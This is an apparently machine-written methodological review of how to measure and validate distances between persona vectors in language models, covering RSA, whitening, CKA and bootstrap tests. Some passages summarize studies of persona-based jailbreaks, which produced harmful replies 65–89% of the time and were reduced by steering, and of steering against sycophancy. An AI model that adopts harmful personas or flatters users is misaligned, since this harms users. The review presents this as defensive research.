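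When all the personas are equally noisy, noise adds a constant to ordinary squared distances, so a correlation, which ignores that constant, suits them better than a cosine. Cross-validated distances have a meaningful zero, and Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend the cosine for them because it uses that zero. In one of their simulations, two theories predicted the same two categories but different ratios of within-category to between-category distance. Pearson correlation identified the right theory only half the time, as guessing would, because telling the theories apart required the zero point.

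Cosines between matrices are harder to interpret because nearly all distances are positive. A matrix in which every persona is equally far from every other has a cosine of 0.93 with a matrix whose distances are 10, 20 and 30, even though the first contains no information about which personas are alike. Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest reporting the uniform matrix's cosine as a baseline.

A positive correlation can also be weak evidence. Schütt warns that even very different representations tend to have positively correlated distance matrices, because almost all of them place physically similar stimuli close together. Similarly worded system prompts could raise the correlation between persona matrices in the same way. A theory's correlation is more informative when compared with those of rival theories, including one based only on the prompts' wording, and with the noise ceiling.

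### Why the distances are not independent

Lu and colleagues' 275 roles give 37,675 pairwise distances, but each role appears in 274 of them. If an odd prompt distorts the pirate's vector, all 274 of the pirate's distances change together.

Diedrichsen and colleagues calculate the size of this effect for conditions with no true differences and equal, independent noise. Errors in two distances that share a condition correlate at 0.25, and errors in distances that share no condition are uncorrelated. The shared condition supplies half the noise in each difference, so the differences correlate at 0.5, and squaring them to get distances lowers the correlation to 0.5² = 0.25.

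With 275 personas, each distance shares a persona with 546 others. Even a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of distances that share a persona therefore makes the variance of the average distance 1 + 546 × 0.25 = 137.5 times what it would be if the errors were independent. The 37,675 distances estimate this average only as precisely as 37,675/137.5 = 274 independent ones would. In a standard test that treats the distances as independent, a correlation of just over 0.01 between two matrices would be significant.

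The usual remedy is the Mantel test. It shuffles the persona names on one matrix thousands of times, moving whole rows and columns together, and recomputes the correlation after each shuffle. Each shuffle preserves the dependence between distances, so the shuffled correlations show how large a correlation can arise by chance. The test checks only whether two matrices are related, not whether one theory fits better than another.

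### The whitened comparison

Dependence also affects how well a measure can distinguish between theories. Noise in one persona's vector changes a whole row of the matrix, so patterns that affect whole rows are less reliable than differences between individual pairs. A plain correlation or cosine does not take this into account. Diedrichsen and colleagues correct for it with V, the covariance matrix of the errors in the distances:

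whitened cosine = dᵀV⁻¹m / √[(dᵀV⁻¹d)(mᵀV⁻¹m)]

Here d and m are the lists of distances from the two matrices. This is noise normalization again, applied to distances instead of units. When d contains cross-validated distances, the result is called the whitened unbiased cosine similarity.

The exact V depends on the true distances, which are unknown, so they compute V as if all the distances were zero. V then depends only on the noise in each condition and any noise the conditions share. For K equally noisy conditions, the overall level of the distances has K times the noise variance of most other patterns in the matrix. Patterns in which some conditions are farther than others from all the rest have K/2 times the variance of those same patterns. Whitening gives these noisier patterns less weight. V can also account for unequal noise, so that distances to a role with only ten responses count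 for less.

Diedrichsen and colleagues tested whitening on simulated data based on three published brain-imaging experiments, two on finger movements and one on pictures of objects. With whitening, they identified the correct theory more often, in many cases almost as often as with the best possible test. They then relabelled one simulated dataset to have 5, 10, 20 or 40 conditions, with fewer repetitions of each. The advantage of whitening grew with the number of conditions, which suggests it would help most in studies with hundreds of personas. They report that whitening never made the choice of theory less accurate. In Schütt's tests on recordings from mouse visual cortex, whitening was better on average, but the plain measures did slightly better for some brain areas.

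### Generalizing to new personas and new models

A researcher might want to know whether persona distances depend more on a character's occupation or on its morals. A simple approach is to score how well each one predicts the distances in each language model, then compare the two sets of scores with a t-test across models. This test treats the models as a sample but the personas as fixed.

In a simulation by Schütt, two theories performed equally well over 1,000 conditions, but each simulated experiment used a smaller random selection of them, which favoured one theory by chance. Tests that treated only the subjects as a sample should have given a significant difference in about 5% of experiments, but with 40 subjects they gave one in 60%. Adding subjects increased the error rate because it measured the chance advantage more precisely. Tests that also treated the conditions as a sample kept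 the error rate below 5%.

These tests use a bootstrap, which resamples the conditions with replacement and measures how much the theories' scores vary. Some conditions will appear twice, and the researcher leaves out the distance between the two copies because it is zero in every matrix and would inflate the agreement.

To generalize to new subjects as well, the researcher can resample both at once, but this counts the noise three times:

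true variance = subjects + conditions + noise

two-way bootstrap = subjects + conditions + 3 × noise

"Noise" here includes any effect specific to one combination of subject and condition. A bootstrap over subjects alone includes the noise once, as does a bootstrap over conditions alone, so Schütt combines all three:

corrected variance = 2 × (subject bootstrap + condition bootstrap) − two-way bootstrap

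If subjects contribute a variance of 1, conditions 4 and noise 2, the true total is 7. The two-way bootstrap gives 11, while bootstrapping subjects alone gives 3 and conditions alone gives 6, so the corrected estimate is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7.

Schütt checked the method on brain data simulated with AlexNet, an image-recognition network, where the correct answer was known. The corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 conditions. A wrong theory significantly outperformed the right one in only 0.3% of the simulations. The estimate was also accurate for the mouse recordings with at least 40 images. The human fMRI data came from only five participants, so Schütt could test generalization to new images but not to new people.

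The subjects in a persona study are language models, and there are often only three. The degrees of freedom in Schütt's t-test are the smaller of the two sample sizes minus one. Three models give two degrees of freedom, so a difference has to be at least 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 2 in a large sample.

When a study has too few subjects, such as two monkeys, Schütt advises limiting the conclusions to those subjects. A persona researcher can do the same by resampling personas separately within Gemma, Qwen and Llama and reporting three results. Each result would generalize to new personas in that model. Resampling personas is unnecessary if the study includes every persona of interest, such as the four characters in a company's product.

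### One agent and its paraphrases

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) shows how treating distances as independent can exaggerate the evidence. Vasilenko tested whether a document that defines an AI agent's identity puts a model in a stable region of its activation space. The document is 609 words long, mostly in Russian, and describes the drives, memory and commands of an agent called YAR. Vasilenko compared this document and seven handwritten paraphrases of it with seven control documents that describe other agents, such as a financial analyst and a fitness coach. He ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct once and averaged the activations over all its tokens to get one vector per document. At layer 8, the eight YAR documents had an average cosine distance of 0.0106 from each other and 0.0260 from the controls.

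Vasilenko used Welch's t-test to compare the 28 distances within the YAR group with the 56 between the groups, and obtained p-values below 10⁻²⁷ at all three layers tested. The test treats these 84 distances as independent observations, but they come from only 15 documents. A suitable test would shuffle the labels on the documents. There are 6,435 ways to label eight of the 15 as YAR, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/6,435, or about 0.00016, which is still strong evidence but far weaker than the t-test suggests.

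The study also reports p < 10⁻⁴ from a permutation test in which none of 10,000 shuffles exceeded the observed difference. It does not specify whether the test shuffled documents or distances. Shuffling distances would have the same flaw as the t-test. Shuffling documents would reproduce the original labels once or twice in 10,000 tries, and a correct p-value counts those ties with the observed difference.

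The error is clearer in another comparison, which uses only three control documents. There are 165 ways to split 11 documents into groups of eight and three, so the p-value cannot be below 0.006, yet Vasilenko again reports p < 10⁻⁴. The test must have either shuffled the distances or ignored the ties. The clustering is still not in doubt, because the corrected minimum p-values would be below the study's threshold of 0.0167.

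The study's control experiments are more convincing than its p-values. Three control documents match the YAR document's 11 section headings, command vocabulary and length, but describe an accountant, a teacher and a fitness coach. At layer 16, their average distance from the YAR documents was 0.0258, compared with 0.0329 for the original controls and 0.0121 within the YAR group. Matching the structure therefore removes only about a third of the gap between the original controls' distance and the distance within the YAR group. Vasilenko's estimate is lower, attributing about 15% of the effect in Llama to structure. The main result also held in Gemma 2 9B, where the layer 8 distances were 0.0035 within the group and 0.0107 between groups. In Gemma's later layers, matching the structure made no detectable difference.

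But these results concern one identity. Vasilenko also tested paraphrases of one of the controls, a financial analyst called Sigma, and they clustered too, with an average distance of 0.0120 at layer 8 in Llama. Vasilenko accepts that paraphrases of any coherent document will probably cluster. The YAR versions were slightly closer together than the Sigma versions at every layer tested in both models, but that compares only two agents, and adding paraphrases wouldn't change this. To draw conclusions about agent identities in general, a study would need to test several paraphrases for each of perhaps 20 agents and resample the agents.

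It is also unclear whether the vectors capture the agent's identity or just the document's content. Paraphrases that mention the same user, topics and commands could have similar average activations even if the model never adopts the role. The activation at the last token, which can draw on the whole document, showed no clustering. At layer 8, the average distance was 0.234 within the YAR group and 0.238 between groups. Vasilenko suggests that the last token mainly reflects what text is likely to come next. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while models answered questions in their assigned roles. Doing the same for YAR would test more directly whether the model adopts the identity.

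Another of Vasilenko's experiments shows that much of a cosine distance can come from the type of text. At layer 24 in Llama, a scientific paper about YAR closed 65% of the distance between a neutral prompt and the YAR documents, and an unrelated paper about protein folding closed 55%.

### Persona vectors and human questionnaires

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) compared whole matrices. The human data came from 272 Taiwanese students, who completed seven questionnaires with 16 subscales, including loneliness, empathic concern and life satisfaction. The researchers made a trait vector for each subscale, using system prompts that listed answers to all 114 questionnaire items. They set the answers for the chosen subscale to the highest or lowest value and chose the rest at random. The vector is the difference in mean activation between the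 high and low versions, averaged over ten sets of random answers and 20 open-ended questions.

Randomizing the other answers is a good design choice because the prompts for high loneliness then don't also specify low life satisfaction, and so don't themselves force the two vectors to be opposites.

The researchers then compared the 120 cosines between vectors with the correlations between the same subscales in the students' answers. The matrix correlation was 0.66 in Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct but 0.13 in its base version. It was 0.42 in Qwen 7B Instruct and 0.37 in Llama 8B Instruct, and no base model exceeded 0.14. Controlling for similar wording in the questionnaire items made almost no difference.

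The 0.66 comes from the layer with the best match, and a layer fixed at 60% of the network's depth gives 0.51. Hsu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.75, obtained by resampling the pairs. They call it descriptive because the pairs are not independent. Leaving out one subscale at a time gives values between 0.63 and 0.71, so the result does not depend on any single subscale.

The difference between 0.66 and 0.13 suggests that instruction tuning organizes these traits in a more human-like way, though noisier vectors in the base model could also produce a low correlation. Hsu and colleagues measured the vectors' split-half reliability and warn that reliability in the smaller models was too limited for near-zero results to mean much. The text gives no reliability value for the 14B base model.

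The paper includes a simulation that uses reliability as an input. Working backwards from its results gives two more reliability estimates, about 0.6 for Qwen 14B Instruct and 0.1 for Qwen 3B Instruct. The 3B model's vectors were therefore mostly noise, so its matrix correlation of 0.03 is weak evidence about how it represents the traits.

A rough calculation shows how noisy the 14B base model's vectors would have to be. If all the vectors have reliability ρ, noise shrinks every cosine by the same factor, which does not affect the matrix correlation. However, the noise in different vectors also overlaps by chance, which adds random error to the cosines. Suppose the true cosines have a standard deviation of s across pairs, and the noise is spread evenly over D dimensions. The matrix correlation is then multiplied by approximately

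ρs / √[ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²)/D]

With s = 0.3 and D = 100, this factor is 0.91 for a reliability of 0.6 and 0.29 for a reliability of 0.1. At a reliability of 0.6, the instruct model's correlation of 0.66 would correspond to a true value of about 0.72. If the base model had the same true value, its correlation of 0.13 would imply that its vectors have a reliability of only about 0.06.

That would be very low for a 14B model, but it is possible. A base model may drift out of character as it continues the text, which would leave less of the assigned trait in the average activation. Reporting the reliability for both models would show whether noise is a plausible explanation. If the base model's vectors were about as reliable as the instruct model's, the difference would be much stronger evidence that instruction tuning has an effect.

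Hsu and colleagues also found that the matrix correlation was higher in models whose questionnaire answers exaggerated the human correlations more (r = 0.68 across 14 models). Those models come from only two families, and the researchers note that variants within a family are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than 14.

### Centered kernel alignment and its bias

Many machine learning researchers use centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead of correlating distances. They center the patterns, compute the dot product of every pair of conditions, including each condition with itself, and put the results in a table G. CKA is the cosine between two such tables:

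CKA = Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ²)

where A and B are the G tables for the two systems. A value of 1 means that the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that CKA equals the whitened cosine of ordinary squared distances when the noise is equal and independent across conditions. CKA therefore accounts for the dependence between distances. It is also easier to compute, since V has 1.4 billion entries for 275 personas, while G has about 76,000.

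However, CKA also has the upward bias of ordinary distances. Suppose the vectors for 275 personas are pure noise in two models, spread evenly over 5,000 dimensions. The expected CKA is about 5,000/(5,000 + 275) = 0.95, even though the models have nothing in common. This happens because each vector has a large dot product with itself and small ones with the others, so the two models' tables of dot products look almost the same.

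A widely used correction removes the terms in which a condition is paired with itself. It works for the top of the CKA formula but leaves a bias in the bottom, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, explain. Brain researchers record only a small sample of neurons. The bottom of the formula multiplies each table by itself, so it includes products of a neuron with itself, which make it too large and CKA too small. The estimate is approximately the true CKA multiplied by

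1 / √[(1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)]

Here Q is the number of neurons recorded in each system and γ is the effective number of dimensions in its representation. For two identical representations with 300 effective dimensions and 200 recorded neurons each, the factor is 1/(1 + 299/200) = 0.40, although the true CKA is 1. Chun and colleagues correct this bias by also leaving out the products of a neuron with itself. In simulations, their estimate stayed close to the true value even with few neurons.

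This second bias hardly matters for personas, because researchers usually record every unit in a layer. Even if 4,096 units were a sample from a larger population, a persona space with 20 dimensions would lose less than 1%. The number of personas and the noise in their vectors matter much more.

Chun and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate still has a small bias, because it divides one uncertain quantity by another. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. A coin that lands heads with probability p gives a simpler example of how this can happen. No formula based on a fixed number of flips can estimate 1/p without bias, because the average result of any such formula is a polynomial in p, and 1/p is not. The whitened unbiased cosine is also a ratio, so it can have a small bias too, and "unbiased" refers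 only to the distances that go into it.

Xiong and colleagues study an alternative that avoids division, the centered kernel distance (CKD). Its square is the average squared difference between the entries of the two tables:

CKD² = average of Aᵢⱼ² + average of Bᵢⱼ² − 2 × average of AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ

Each of the three averages has an unbiased estimator, so their combination does too. For M conditions and N units in each system, the upper limit on the variance of the estimate depends on 1/M + 2/N. With 275 personas and 4,096 units, 1/M is 0.0036 and 2/N is 0.0005, so adding personas would improve the estimate much more than adding units.

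Xiong and colleagues also show that when noise affects many neurons together, an unbiased estimate requires two independent measurements of each condition. Each persona vector also needs two independent measurements, because an odd prompt or question can shift thousands of units at once.

CKD's drawback is that it depends on scale. If two models arrange their personas identically but one has activations twice as long, the distance between the models is not zero. Dividing by each model's overall spread would fix this, but it would also bring back a ratio and the bias that comes with it. Xiong and colleagues favour using several measures together and do not claim that CKD is better in general.

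CKD is most useful for comparing versions of one model, such as before and after fine-tuning, where a change in scale may be part of the result. For models from different families, the whitened cosine of cross-validated distances is more practical. Its remaining bias should be small if there are many personas and the matrices from independent halves of the data agree closely.

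## Checking persona distances against survey answers and behaviour

A distance between two personas is reliable if measuring it again would give about the same answer. For example, two halves of a dataset may give almost the same distance between a pirate persona and a judge persona. The distance is valid only if it also reflects what the researcher claims it does, such as how similar the personas' opinions are. Validity requires some reliability, because a noisy measurement can't closely match anything else. But a highly reliable distance can still reflect the wrong thing, such as the wording of the prompts.

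*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what actually influenced its answer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors made from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, so the direction was partly repeatable. But adding these vectors to the activations had no effect on behaviour.

Testing validity therefore takes evidence from outside the activations, such as people's survey answers or the model's own behaviour.

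### Demographic groups in Mistral-7B

Robbani's comparison of Mistral-7B with the Pew surveys applies many of the controls discussed so far. Its 169 demographic groups fall into six types of 18 to 33 groups, and each type combines two attributes, such as age and party or race and religion. Robbani described each group with four prompt templates, including third-person, first-person and profile versions, and computed the distances between groups at 1,089 places in the network: 33 points along the main activation vector, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks.

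The first results came from one template and the main activation vector at layer 17. Over all the groups together, the model's distances and the survey's correlated at only 0.185. The activations were strongly anisotropic, and centering them raised the correlation to 0.301. But centering lowered it within each of the three types that Robbani checked:

| Group type | Raw | Centered |
|---|---|---|
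| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Robbani concludes that centering only aligned the scale of the distances between types. The earlier example with office workers and monsters showed the same danger. Robbani therefore left the activations uncentered and scored each type separately.

Averaging the activations from the four templates helped more. For race and religion, the weakest type, the correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.27, though some of that gain may come from the choice of layer, because the first figure is for layer 17 and the second is for the best layer. The wording of the template still clearly mattered. In the attention head that best matched the survey for this type, the correlation was 0.16 with one template and 0.45 with another, so a researcher who used only one of them could have reported either a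 weak match or a fairly good one.

### Correcting for the search

Choosing the best of many locations inflates the result. Suppose no attention head carries any information about opinions, and the heads' correlations with the survey vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 1,024 independent correlations would still typically be about 0.32.

To find out how high the best score could get by chance, Robbani shuffled the group names on the survey matrix 2,000 times, each time recomputing the correlation for every head and keeping the highest. The 95th percentile of these chance maxima ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 across the six types, and the real maximum was above it in every type.

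This test shows that the match is not just luck, but the best head's score still overstates the strength of the match. To correct for this, Robbani picked the best head using three templates and scored it on the fourth. In a separate analysis, the head was picked using half of the groups and scored on the other half. For age and party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63.

Holding out groups is in one respect a stricter check than holding out templates, because all four templates describe the same groups with the same words. A head that happens to suit those groups would still do well on a new template.

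| Group type | Best point on the main vector | Best head | Best head, corrected for the search | One fixed head, controlling for word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.59 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.35 |
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.59 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.58 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.37 |
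| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.23 |

The last column uses a single head in layer 11, which matched the survey significantly in every type. Fixing one head in advance avoids the search, but Robbani had noticed this one because it kept appearing among the ten best. Qwen3-8B-Base and two models trained from it to simulate people provide better evidence. One head there also matched the survey fairly well in five of the six types, though in a different layer.

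Heads might also score better just because they are smaller, with 128 numbers each compared with 4,096 in the main vector. Robbani tested this with 1,024 random 128-number projections of the main vector. The projections scored about as well as the main vector, and the heads still did better in five of the six types.

A persona researcher who picks a layer after seeing the results needs to make a similar correction or also report the result for a layer fixed by depth, as Hsu and colleagues did.

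### Noise and word similarity

The corrected correlations are well below 1, mostly because the model's arrangement of the groups differs from the groups' opinions, and less because of noise. Robbani simulated new samples of respondents and found that the survey distances had a reliability of at least 0.985. For the fixed head, matrices from two pairs of templates correlated at 0.72 to 0.94. Together these give noise ceilings of 0.84 to 0.96, and the observed correlations were 39% to 74% of those ceilings.

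The true ceilings may be slightly higher, because two templates give a noisier matrix than the average of all four and Robbani doesn't mention a Spearman–Brown correction. Applying it would raise the lowest template reliability from 0.72 to 0.84 and make the shortfall a little larger.

Persona distances could also match the survey distances because of the words in the prompts. "High school graduate" and "college graduate" are similar phrases, and the people they describe may have similar opinions. Robbani measured the similarity of the phrases with a small text-embedding model and found that it correlated with the survey distances at 0.21 to 0.64. After controlling for phrase similarity, the correlation between persona and survey distances remained significant in five of the six types, but for education and income it fell from 0.67 to 0.35.

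The formula for a partial correlation shows how much of that match follows the words. With r_hs for the correlation between head and survey, r_hw for head and words, and r_sw for survey and words,

partial correlation = (r_hs − r_hw r_sw) / √[(1 − r_hw²)(1 − r_sw²)]

Putting in 0.67 for r_hs, 0.64 for r_sw and 0.35 for the result gives r_hw of about 0.8. So for education and income, the head's distances follow the similarity of the phrases more closely than they follow people's opinions. Persona studies could run the same check using the text of their system prompts.

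### Corrections the study did not make

Robbani did not use cross-validated distances, noise normalization or the whitened comparison. The four templates could easily have been split into two pairs for cross-validation. This step could matter most for the types that include race, whose results depended most on the template.

The survey distances have the same upward bias as ordinary distances between activations. Suppose two groups have identical opinions and are evenly split on a yes-or-no question. With 132 respondents in each group, the median in the data, their samples would differ by about 5 percentage points on average. With 30, the minimum, they would differ by about 10. Small groups therefore look more distinctive than they are. The high reliability of the survey distances doesn't rule this out, because the simulated samples were the same sizes as the real ones and so had the same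 bias.

Different pairs of groups also had different questions in common. When Robbani kept only the questions that every group in a type had answered, the fixed head's correlation for education and income fell from 0.66 to 0.44. It fell less for age and party (0.68 to 0.64) and for religion and party (0.61 to 0.56). The three types that include race had no question that every group had answered.

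### Whether the model uses the arrangement

A model could arrange the groups accurately without using that information when it answers. Robbani tested this by changing the entire identity in the prompt and measuring how far the predicted answers, read from the probabilities of the answer letters, moved towards the new group's real answers. The average movement was about 0.004, less than 2% of the average error of about 0.37. The figure was 3.2% on a different set of questions and 3.9% for an instruction-tuned version of Mistral.

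Robbani then used activation patching, which replaces activations from one prompt with those from another. The experiment replaced the output of all 32 heads in one layer, at the token that states the identity, with their output for a different group. Each type had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair. Answers about the same pair are not independent, so Robbani treated the pairs, not the 240 answers, as the unit of analysis.

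At layer 11, race and ideology was the only persona type with an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.002). Patching moved predictions towards the new group 42% as far as changing the whole prompt did. Yet this type had one of the weakest matches with the survey, while education and income, which had one of the strongest, showed no clear effect at any layer. Replacing the single fixed head never produced a significant shift in the right direction, and for race and religion it consistently moved predictions in the wrong direction.

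These experiments cover one model and six types, too few to estimate how closely an arrangement's influence on answers follows its accuracy. A model might also store the same information in several layers, so that changing one has little effect. Still, the results show that the best-matching arrangement need not be the one that most influences answers.

The arrangement also changed once the prompt contained a survey question, and the distances mostly became a less valid measure of opinion. The fixed head's correlation with the survey fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income and from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party, though it rose from 0.33 to 0.49 for race and religion. Noise can't explain the drops, because the new distances were more reliable than the original ones, with a split-half reliability of 0.98 to 0.99 in the five types where Robbani could measure it. A persona study that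 records activations from the system prompt alone could miss a similar change.

Robbani also trained a linear probe to predict each group's answers from the activations. Its predictions were 22% to 30% closer to the survey answers than the model's own answers were. But a simple average of the other groups' real answers was even closer, and the probe's predictions gave little indication of which groups agreed most with a given statement. An arrangement that matches opinions averaged over hundreds of questions may not help much in predicting answers to any single question.

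### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues checked their Assistant Axis against behaviour. They had models play each of the 275 roles while answering an unrelated question, then sent one of 440 harmful requests. The farther the first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the model gave a harmful reply to the request that followed. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies.

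Answers near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies, but a position far from that end was less informative about whether harmful replies would follow. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Lu and colleagues interpret distance from the Assistant as making harmful traits possible. The axis is therefore a reasonable measure of how far a model has moved from its usual persona, but a poor measure of how dangerous the new persona is.

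A correlation like this could arise even if the axis didn't affect the model's behaviour, because the role prompt affects both the activations and the replies. Steering is a stronger test. Without steering, jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant significantly reduced the harmful replies, often because the model answered with harmless advice. Lu and colleagues also tried adjusting the activations only when they fell below a set level on the axis, which cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability.

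### Dissimilar vectors with similar effects

*Playing Devil's Advocate* used sycophancy to test whether vectors at right angles have unrelated effects, as they would if cosine similarity measured what vectors do. Its baseline was a vector built for sycophancy from about 2,000 questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer. The study compared this vector with directions for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, each made by subtracting the default Assistant vector from the published role vector. Their cosines with the sycophancy vector were all at most 0.17 in absolute value.

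Each test question gave a user's opinion on a philosophical issue and asked the model to choose between two answers. The measure was the log-probability of the answer that agreed with the user minus that of the other answer. On average, steering towards the three roles reduced this difference 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen.

The overlap between the vectors doesn't explain this. In Gemma, the three roles' cosines with the sycophancy vector were zero or slightly positive, so any overlap should have made the model more sycophantic. In Qwen, the cosines were negative but no larger than about 0.11 in magnitude. If the effects came only from the overlap and were proportional to it, the roles would have had at most about 11% of the sycophancy vector's effect.

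Two other results weaken the comparison. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy, and the three roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Gemma they were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond it, which is stronger evidence that the effect is specific to those directions. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. When sycophancy is measured by how often the model chose the sycophantic answer, the roles achieved about 103% of the sycophancy vector's reduction in Gemma and 62% in Qwen, which reverses the order of the two models.

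The low cosines may partly reflect how the vectors were made. The sycophancy vector comes from the last token of a prompt, while the role vectors are averages over whole responses. Even vectors for the same trait can differ this much if they are made differently. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that in a small Llama model, sycophancy vectors trained to act at one layer were nearly at right angles to those trained to act at every layer, even when compared at the same layer.

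*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why this can happen. For small changes, adding a vector v to the activations changes the output by approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each unit. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Suppose a model has two units and its output depends only on the first. Adding (1, 3) then has the same effect as adding (1, −3), although the cosine between them is −0.8. Vectors with opposite effects can also have a high cosine, such as 0.998 for (0.1, 3) and (−0.1, 3).

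Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of making a vector for each of five traits in two models. The cosines between the two vectors for each trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting outputs differed by no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two vectors that barely changed the output would also give similar results, so the finding is most informative for traits that the vectors clearly shifted.

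### How well cosine predicts side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) directly measured how similarity relates to effect in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviours, such as giving examples or admitting uncertainty, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They made a vector for each behaviour, kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were made for, and steered the model with each at five strengths. A judge model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, which showed how steering one behaviour affected the others.

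Raw cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects. The best of several alternative measures reached 23%. Whitening the vectors raised the share explained from 6% to about 21% in one Gemma model and from 1% to 23% in the other, but lowered it slightly in Qwen. Noise explains little of the poor fit, because side effects measured on two separate sets of prompts correlated at 0.73 to 0.86.

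One cause is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects depend on which behaviour is steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Each pair has only one cosine similarity, so its sign can't match both effects in these cases.

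Behaviours with similar vectors tend to have somewhat similar effects overall, even though the cosine between two vectors is a poor guide to how steering one behaviour will change the other. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues took the other behaviour with the most similar vector and used its side effects as a prediction. These predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.52 with the measured side effects, out of a possible 0.83 to 0.91.

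*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation, across 50 behaviours, between the length of a vector (how far apart the positive and negative examples were) and how well steering worked. So two personas may be far apart in the activations even if the direction between them has little influence on the output.

Ong and colleagues' method would also work for personas. A researcher could add each role vector to the default Assistant, score the responses on a fixed list of behaviours, and build a dissimilarity matrix from the scores. They could then use RSA to compare this matrix with the matrix of distances between the role vectors, with a noise ceiling for both matrices and a baseline for the wording of the prompts.

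### One vector, several effects

A vector's effect can depend on the persona the model is already playing. For example, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe only on the Assistant and used its weights as a preference vector. An evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, yet the probe's predictions for the evil persona correlated at 0.24 with that persona's own choices. Adding the vector to one task's tokens and subtracting it from another's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to 95%, averaged over six personas.

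Adding the same vector appeared to make the evil persona more evil in its answers to open-ended questions. It also changed the Assistant's answers to those questions, but did not make the Assistant measurably more evil. A researcher who had tested only the Assistant might have called this a vector for harmlessness, because the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones. That label would have been wrong however reliable the Assistant result was, because under the evil persona the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones.

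Gilg and colleagues also checked whether the text alone could explain the reversal, much as Robbani did with word similarity. They embedded the same conversations with a separate text-embedding model and trained a second probe on those embeddings. This probe scored harmful tasks lower under both personas, so the reversal seems to reflect how Gemma represents the tasks while playing the evil persona.

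When Frising and Balcells tried to steer the model with their Big Five directions, explicit personality descriptions in the prompt also consistently outweighed the directions, which are therefore more valid for measuring personality than for controlling it.

The strength of steering also matters. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. The four scaled vectors point the same way, so their pairwise cosines are all 1. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

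One objection is that Hewitt used optimization to find vectors with these properties, whereas persona vectors are differences between averages of ordinary activations. Hewitt replies that such averages are also unnatural in a space with so many dimensions, and invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. This is a fair challenge to the general theory that directions correspond to concepts, but it doesn't show that ordinary persona vectors behave like the optimized ones. Ong and colleagues computed their behaviour vectors as differences between averages, and the vectors' effects grew almost in proportion to their strength as long as the text stayed coherent.

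Ordinary steering vectors can also have different effects at higher strengths. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen it was a debugger and steered it moderately away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as a software developer called Alex Carter. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to the god of the code. A comparison of two personas' effects may therefore give different results at different strengths.

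Steering with two ordinary vectors at once doesn't always produce both traits either. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits. Some pairs suppressed both traits, but this never happened when the model already showed one of the two by default. Traits can also interfere with each other when the cosine between their vectors is zero. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that putting the vectors at right angles before adding them made steering more robust, but some interference remained.
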